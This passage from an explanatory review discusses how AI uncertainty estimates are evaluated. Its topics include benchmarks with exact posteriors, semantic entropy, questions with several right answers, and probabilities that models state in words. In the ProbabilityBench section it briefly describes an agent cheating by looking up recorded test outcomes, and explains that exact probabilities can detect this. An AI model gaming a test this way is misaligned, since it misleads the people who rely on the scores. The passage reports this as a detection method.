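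Every method's estimates matched posterior variance better than they matched expected regret, so they largely missed the deployment gap. This is difficult to avoid, because a method that could work out the size and direction of its own gap could correct its prediction and remove the gap. Held-out errors can be used to estimate the gap's approximate size, but only if the noise can be separated from them.

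Every method's uncertainty estimates agreed only weakly with regret, but this is less of a fault than it seems, because even perfect estimates of the posterior's width would predict individual errors poorly. Suppose a learner predicts the exact posterior mean, and the posterior is bell-shaped and twice as wide at one input as at another. If the errors at the two inputs are independent, the error is larger at the more uncertain input only about 70% of the time.

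Researchers can also test a single component of a method when the true uncertainty is known. Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation, which SNGP uses to keep different inputs apart, to eight other neural methods. For the four that estimate model uncertainty from a single network's features, the correlation between their estimates and expected regret rose by 0.10 to 0.11. A strong penalty on large weights, used as a control, produced at most about half that gain. Spectral normalisation did not improve ensembles or dropout.

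### How much entanglement is excessive

A correlation between estimates of data and model uncertainty isn't necessarily an error, as Paplhám and colleagues pointed out. Noisier labels leave the function less certain, so some correlation is expected. In these tasks, true data uncertainty and posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Wizgall and colleagues define *excess entanglement* as the correlation between a method's two estimates minus the correlation between the true quantities.

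| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess, truth as posterior variance | Excess, truth as expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Gaussian process with modelled noise | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP with modelled noise | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
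| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

Whether the ensemble's estimates count as too closely linked or not linked enough depends on the choice of definition. With posterior variance as the truth, most of the excesses are small, and Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. (Mucsányi worked on both studies.) But that benchmark used image classifiers and the entropy split, so some of the difference may come from the change of task.

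Low excess entanglement didn't identify the best estimates either. The ensemble had less of it than SNGP and the Gaussian process with modelled noise, but these two ranked the inputs more accurately.

The evidential methods have a known structural fault. They output several parameters, including ν, and estimate model uncertainty as data uncertainty divided by ν. If ν hardly varies between inputs, the two estimates rank the inputs in the same order. The training labels don't determine ν well, because the other parameters can compensate for a change in it. Raising ν from 1 to 9 can reduce model uncertainty's share of the total from one half to one tenth without changing the predicted distribution of outcomes.

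### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also used the benchmark to test out-of-distribution detection as a substitute for comparison with the true uncertainty. They trained the methods on white wines and used their estimates of model uncertainty to pick out red ones. Most red wines are chemically far from the white wines, and distance from the training data alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98. The methods' ranking on this task correlated at about 0.78 with their ranking by agreement with expected regret.

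They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The correlation fell to about 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.50. When they ranked the methods by agreement with posterior variance instead, the correlation fell from 0.84 to about zero. Ensembles now detected red wine best, with an AUROC of 0.67.

In the tasks generated by a Gaussian process, predictions for the selected red wines did have more uncertainty than those for the selected white wines, with an exact posterior variance 1.36 times as high. The ensemble's estimate was 1.49 times as high for the reds, but SNGP's was slightly lower. Once the effect of distance was removed, however, SNGP's estimates followed the exact variance much more closely, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble.

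Even the exact posterior variance detected the red wines with an AUROC of 0.643, about the same as the ensemble's 0.645 on those tasks. A classifier trained to tell the two colours apart reached 0.95 across all the tasks. The experiment therefore supports the theoretical argument that model uncertainty isn't the best score for detection, but it covers only one change of data, with 134 selected wines of each colour.

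### Retraining on new datasets

When the process that generates the data is known, researchers can also define true model uncertainty in a fourth way, as the spread of a network's predictions when it is retrained on new datasets from that process. Jürgens and colleagues used this reference distribution to test evidential networks, and Jiménez and colleagues extended the test to other methods. For their curve that oscillates on the left and is noisy on the right, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The table gives the average variance of the predictions.

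| Source of the variance | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble captured about a sixth of the variance. It also missed the bias, the error that remains after averaging over retrained networks. The ensemble's average bias was 0.147, and its square, 0.022, is three times the variance the ensemble estimated.

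Jiménez and colleagues state that every method gave a variance below the reference, but the last two rows of their results show variances far above it for the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They attribute these high values to a failure to learn the curve. There is therefore good evidence that ensembles and dropout generally underestimate the variance, but not that every Bayesian method does.

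They found a similar pattern in records of New York taxi trips. Nobody knows the true process behind these records, but the dataset is large enough to imitate fresh sampling. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from randomness in training. An ensemble trained on one hundredth of the data gave an estimate of 0.0083, close to the variance from training but only about two thirds of the total.

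The retraining spread can also be misleading. If a coin always lands heads, a forecaster who predicts the observed frequency of heads in three throws will predict 1 for every set of throws. The spread of these predictions is zero, although the forecaster can't tell from three heads that the coin never lands tails. The posterior variance of the coin's bias after three heads is 0.027 if all biases were equally plausible beforehand.

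### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

An older approach is to compare methods that need less computation with estimates from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Wizgall and colleagues cite Schweighofer and colleagues (2023), who compared approximate methods with these estimates on synthetic problems. The estimates are a good standard only if the prior suits the problem and the sampling runs long enough.

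Jiménez and colleagues' results show why these conditions matter. Their true curve stays between −1 and 1, and values in that range can't have a variance above 1. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a variance of 2.1, so many of the sampled networks predicted values outside the range. Either the prior allowed such networks and the data didn't rule them out, or the sampling hadn't converged.

Wizgall and colleagues used a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for their network prior. They generated the data with a network drawn from that prior and checked both the agreement between runs and the coverage of the intervals. This makes their reference more trustworthy, but the method required so much computation that they could use only small networks, which are less like the ones developers use.

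### From constructed problems to real data

A reference posterior is correct for a learner who knows the prior and the noise, but for real data nobody knows which prior is right. The choice of prior can change the posterior a great deal. If a prior based on a mint's other coins carries as much information as 100 earlier throws, half of them heads, the posterior variance after two heads in three throws is 0.0024 instead of 0.04.

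Wizgall and colleagues didn't give the methods the prior or the noise level. A method without this information should be less certain than the reference, so a difference between the two isn't always an error. Methods also did better when their assumptions resembled the prior. Tree-based methods, for example, had an average rank of 9.0 on functions made from trees and 12.8 on the others.

The same three methods ranked highest and the same two ranked lowest under all three priors, so the choice of prior is less likely to have decided the overall result. But two of the three priors are closely related, because the network prior produces smooth functions and approaches a Gaussian process as the network gets wider. All the tasks are regression problems with at most 21 inputs, and Wizgall and colleagues leave classification to future work. Good results for Gaussian processes on these tasks are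 weak evidence about large image classifiers.

As in the practical tasks, the main results depend only on the order of the estimates, even though the exact uncertainties were known. The retraining experiments do compare the sizes of the estimates, but they define the true uncertainty differently and use far fewer problems.

In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) directly compared constructed and real data, using networks that assign a class to each point of an image. Their artificial images contained spheres and cubes, some with blurred borders, which three simulated annotators outlined differently. The real images were lung scans on which four people had outlined each nodule. They also trained networks on street scenes from a video game, with some object labels swapped one third of the time, and tested them on real streets.

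They compared data uncertainty with the annotators' disagreement or, in the street scenes, with the label swaps. They had no exact values for model uncertainty, so they tested whether it was higher for unfamiliar images, such as malignant nodules shown to a model trained on benign ones.

| Question | Artificial shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do data measures follow label ambiguity? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
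| Do model measures follow it too? | No | Often | No |
| Do model measures detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do data measures detect them too? | Depends on the ambiguity present | Partly | Mostly not |

Perfect separation, as Kahl and colleagues define it, would give "yes" in the first and third rows and "no" in the others. The results on the artificial shapes came close to this, but those on the lung scans didn't. Kahl and colleagues conclude that success on simulated data doesn't necessarily carry over to real data.

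The lung scans are weaker evidence that the measures were wrong. People disagreed mostly about the borders of nodules, and a network that has seen few nodules is likely to misplace those borders too. True model uncertainty may therefore be high there, and without a reference posterior nobody can tell how high. The two kinds of measure were easier to tell apart in the street scenes, where the swapped labels affected whole objects instead of thin borders.

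## Language models and questions with more than one right answer

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so researchers can compare its output directly with a true label distribution if they have one. A language model writes text, and many sentences can express the same answer. A question may also have several right answers, and usually nobody has defined how often each should come up.

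### Semantic entropy

A language model generates text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The entropy over whole answers therefore includes uncertainty about wording as well as about the facts.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these three answers is 1.36 bits. But the first two mean the same thing, and merging them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. This second figure is the *semantic entropy*. Estimating it takes three steps:

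1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and puts them in the same group if so.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and take the entropy of the groups.

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace them. For example, suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The semantic entropy is then 1.30 bits, however the answers are worded.

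In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used the method to find *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy.

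The grouping step can fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method treated these as conflicting answers. Semantic entropy also does not detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from the training data, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

### The same entropy from ignorance and from knowledge

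Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to measure total uncertainty, and don't try to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Suppose a model is asked where in England Judi Dench was born, and divides its probability evenly between Yorkshire, Lancashire and Kent. The semantic entropy is 1.58 bits, and because only Yorkshire is right, it reflects the model's ignorance. The semantic entropy would also be 1.58 bits if the model were asked to name one essential component of the fire triangle and divided its probability evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen, although all three answers are right.

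Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why semantic entropy nevertheless works well on most benchmarks, where each question has one right answer. The regret is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. High entropy guarantees high regret, because it means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. If none has a probability above 0.5, for example, the regret is at least 1 bit. Regret can also be high when entropy is low, because the model may be confidently wrong, but this is rare if its average loss is low.

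The guarantee no longer holds when a question can have several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that the regret then cannot be determined from the model's answer probabilities alone. With K possible answers, the regret is zero if the true distribution equals the model's, but at least log₂ K bits if the true distribution puts all its probability on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability.

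They extend the argument to mutual information. If three models are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle, the mutual information is 1.58 bits, but the average of their predictions has no regret if the three answers are in fact equally likely. The example shows that mutual information can be a poor guide to the regret of an average. It is weaker evidence against mutual information as a measure of model uncertainty, because each model is badly wrong and the average is right only because their errors cancel.

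### Reference answers counted in Wikipedia

To test estimators on such questions, Tomov and colleagues needed true answer distributions. They took questions from *MAQA* (2024), whose questions can have several right answers, and AmbigQA, which includes questions that people can interpret in more than one way. For each right answer, they counted how often it appeared in English Wikipedia together with keywords from the question, and used another model to check that the text stated the fact. For one question, the answers heat, fuel and oxygen had counts of 31, 32 and 25, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. For a question about a princess in *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 and Anna 91, for an entropy of 0.91 bits. They built distributions for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions, and counts from two other text collections gave similar results.

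They then tested seven estimators on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Each score below is the probability that the question with the higher estimate in a pair also has the higher regret, so guessing gives 0.5. TriviaQA has one right answer per question.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
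| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by each token's relevance | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Change in answers after earlier answers enter the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear predictor on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
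| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information performed well on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. The performance of most estimators dropped less on AmbigQA, where many of the reference distributions have almost no entropy.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. A small model's answers often vary because it hasn't learned any of the right ones, so wide variation is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

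The experiment's weak point is its reference distribution. Wikipedia counts measure how often people write about each answer, but a good assistant has no obvious reason to answer in those proportions. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, yet its regret is about 2.7 bits under the scoring rules, which give each missing answer a probability of 0.01. The instruction-trained models often behaved this way and had zero entropy on most questions. Tomov and colleagues consider this a fault, and acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach the Wikipedia proportions with unlimited data. The near-chance scores depend on the counts, although the proof does not.

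### Probabilities stated in words

The proof applies to methods that use only one distribution over answers. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this limit by having the model output a distribution in each response, such as an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain. The spread within a response represents data uncertainty, so differences between repeated responses can represent model uncertainty. This approach helps only if the model's probabilities are good.

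*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the probabilities that models state against exact values. It simulates peer review, company defaults and secret messages between AI agents, and turns each case into a short memo. The memo leaves out some of the factors that decide the outcome, so the outcome is uncertain, but its probability is known exactly. For a memo about a paper with a 0.86 chance of acceptance, a model that states 0.7 has a regret of 0.10 bits.

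Sixteen models each received 25 memos with known outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average regret on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks. The exact probabilities can also be used to detect cheating. An agent that looks up the recorded test outcomes can reach perfect accuracy on them, but its expected accuracy under the true probabilities stays below the best achievable.

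This is a much more reliable standard than Wikipedia counts, but every question has a yes-or-no answer, so the benchmark avoids the difficulties of wording and of multiple right answers. It also tests only the probabilities, not estimates of model uncertainty. Twenty-five examples leave considerable doubt about the correct probability, and the benchmark doesn't check whether a model's uncertainty estimate reflects how much.

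### Predicting wrong answers

Without a reference distribution, researchers use the usual test of whether uncertainty predicts wrong answers. The result can depend on how they decide which answers are wrong. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) used two automatic judges in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. One judge accepted 52.6% of the answers that the model Qwen3-14B gave on AmbigQA, and the other accepted 33.2%. The stricter judge rejected "2001", for example, when the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year".

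This test also penalises correct estimates of data uncertainty. Any component of the fire triangle counts as a right answer, so an estimator loses points for reporting high uncertainty on that question. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether a question is ambiguous, and used its output to adjust the error prediction. On their scale, abstaining at random scores 0 and abstaining in the best possible order scores 1. For Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised semantic entropy's score from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

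Ambiguity probably explains only part of this gain. When the dataset's ambiguity labels replaced the predictions, the scores rose only to 0.47 and 0.67. The paper suggests that a graded prediction is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The second model's predictions may also carry other clues about errors, since its inputs include several uncertainty measures.

The gradient-norm method, which estimates model uncertainty from how much changes in the weights affect a prediction, gave mixed results on the same kind of test. Grünefeld and colleagues applied it to whole answers by averaging the token probabilities p and taking the gradient of the average. They estimated data uncertainty by averaging p(1 − p) over the tokens. The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors, averaged over four language models. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

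| Estimator | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Data uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

They conclude that a model can get a fact wrong without much uncertainty in its weights. The combined estimate's advantage on TruthfulQA shows that its two parts contain different information about errors, but it doesn't show that either part measures what its name suggests. The data term, for instance, also rises when the model's probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy did much worse on TriviaQA here than in Tomov and colleagues' experiment, which used other models and measured regret instead of judged correctness.

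### Whether these methods only cluster outputs

Chen and colleagues argue that the mainstream methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty are just unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy sorts a model's answers into groups, and graph-based methods link similar answers and estimate how many groups the links form. Both measure how consistent the answers are with one another, so a model that always repeats the same mistake appears perfectly reliable. They extend the argument to methods that ask a model whether its answer is true, because the model's hidden states form separate clusters for high and low scores. That evidence is weak, since the model computes the scores from those hidden states.

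They add that without ground truth, there is no way to settle disagreements between methods. On one question set, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Of the questions on at least one of the lists from semantic entropy and the model's self-assessment, only 8% were on both. For two random lists, the figure would be about 5%.

The best reply Chen and colleagues consider is that uncertainty describes a model's belief, not the truth. If the training data contain a misconception, high confidence may accurately reflect what the model learned, and the fault lies in the training. They object that such confidence is useless as a safeguard. The reply is right in principle about model uncertainty, because misleading data can justify a confident mistake. But it doesn't fully defend semantic entropy, which is calculated from answers sampled with one setting of the weights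 and doesn't show which other settings the training data would allow.

Clustering is also less at fault than the argument implies, because it only defines the classes, and the entropy of an ordinary classifier can't reveal a consistent error either. Farquhar and colleagues show that consistency does help to predict correctness on average. Chen and colleagues reply that averages hide the confident errors that matter most. They propose measuring how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. They also propose testing first on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Such tests would remove the unreliable judge but would still test only total uncertainty.

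### Asking the user what they meant

Suppose half the people who ask when *The Office* ended mean the British series, which ended in 2003, and the other half mean the American one, which ended in 2013. Given only the question, the data uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model responds with a question about which series the user means, the user's answer reduces the data uncertainty to zero.

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that conversations in which a model can ask questions undermine the distinction between data (aleatoric) and model (epistemic) uncertainty. The uncertainty looks irreducible at any fixed point in the conversation, but the model can reduce it by asking another question. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they suggest that the uncertainty becomes aleatoric only when the model decides to stop asking. Ambiguous questions are common, and they cite a finding that 56% of the test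 questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous.

The contradiction arises only if data uncertainty is defined as irreducible. If it is instead defined relative to the recorded input, the user's reply adds to that input, as measurements of the die's motion did. The practical point remains, because a language model can obtain the missing input itself. More text about *The Office* wouldn't show which series this user meant, whereas looking up the date would help if the model had the right series but not the year. The fire triangle question requires neither a reply from the user nor a lookup.

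Some methods estimate this kind of ambiguity by clarifying the question in several ways, answering each version and measuring how much the answers differ. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows that gaps in a model's knowledge can distort the result. A model that doesn't know the dates may give the same year for both series, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same clarification differently, which looks like ambiguity where there is none.

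Their alternative generates clarifications of the question instead of answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. On three benchmarks, it detected ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for answer-based methods, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The improvement in detection is small, and the method doesn't cover questions like the one about the fire triangle, which have several right answers under a single interpretation. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) also reports higher estimates for ambiguous questions, but how clearly the estimates distinguish them from other questions varies between models.

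### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. This rate varies widely between leading models.

The differences don't show how well each model estimates its uncertainty. Two models with identical estimates would get different rates if one answered whenever its confidence exceeded 30% and the other only above 90%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

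The test can't check the split between data and model uncertainty either. A question about a fact normally has one right answer, so there is almost no data uncertainty, and a model can use its total uncertainty alone to decide when to abstain. A model that also refused to name a component of the fire triangle, because it had three right answers to choose from, would score no worse on this test.
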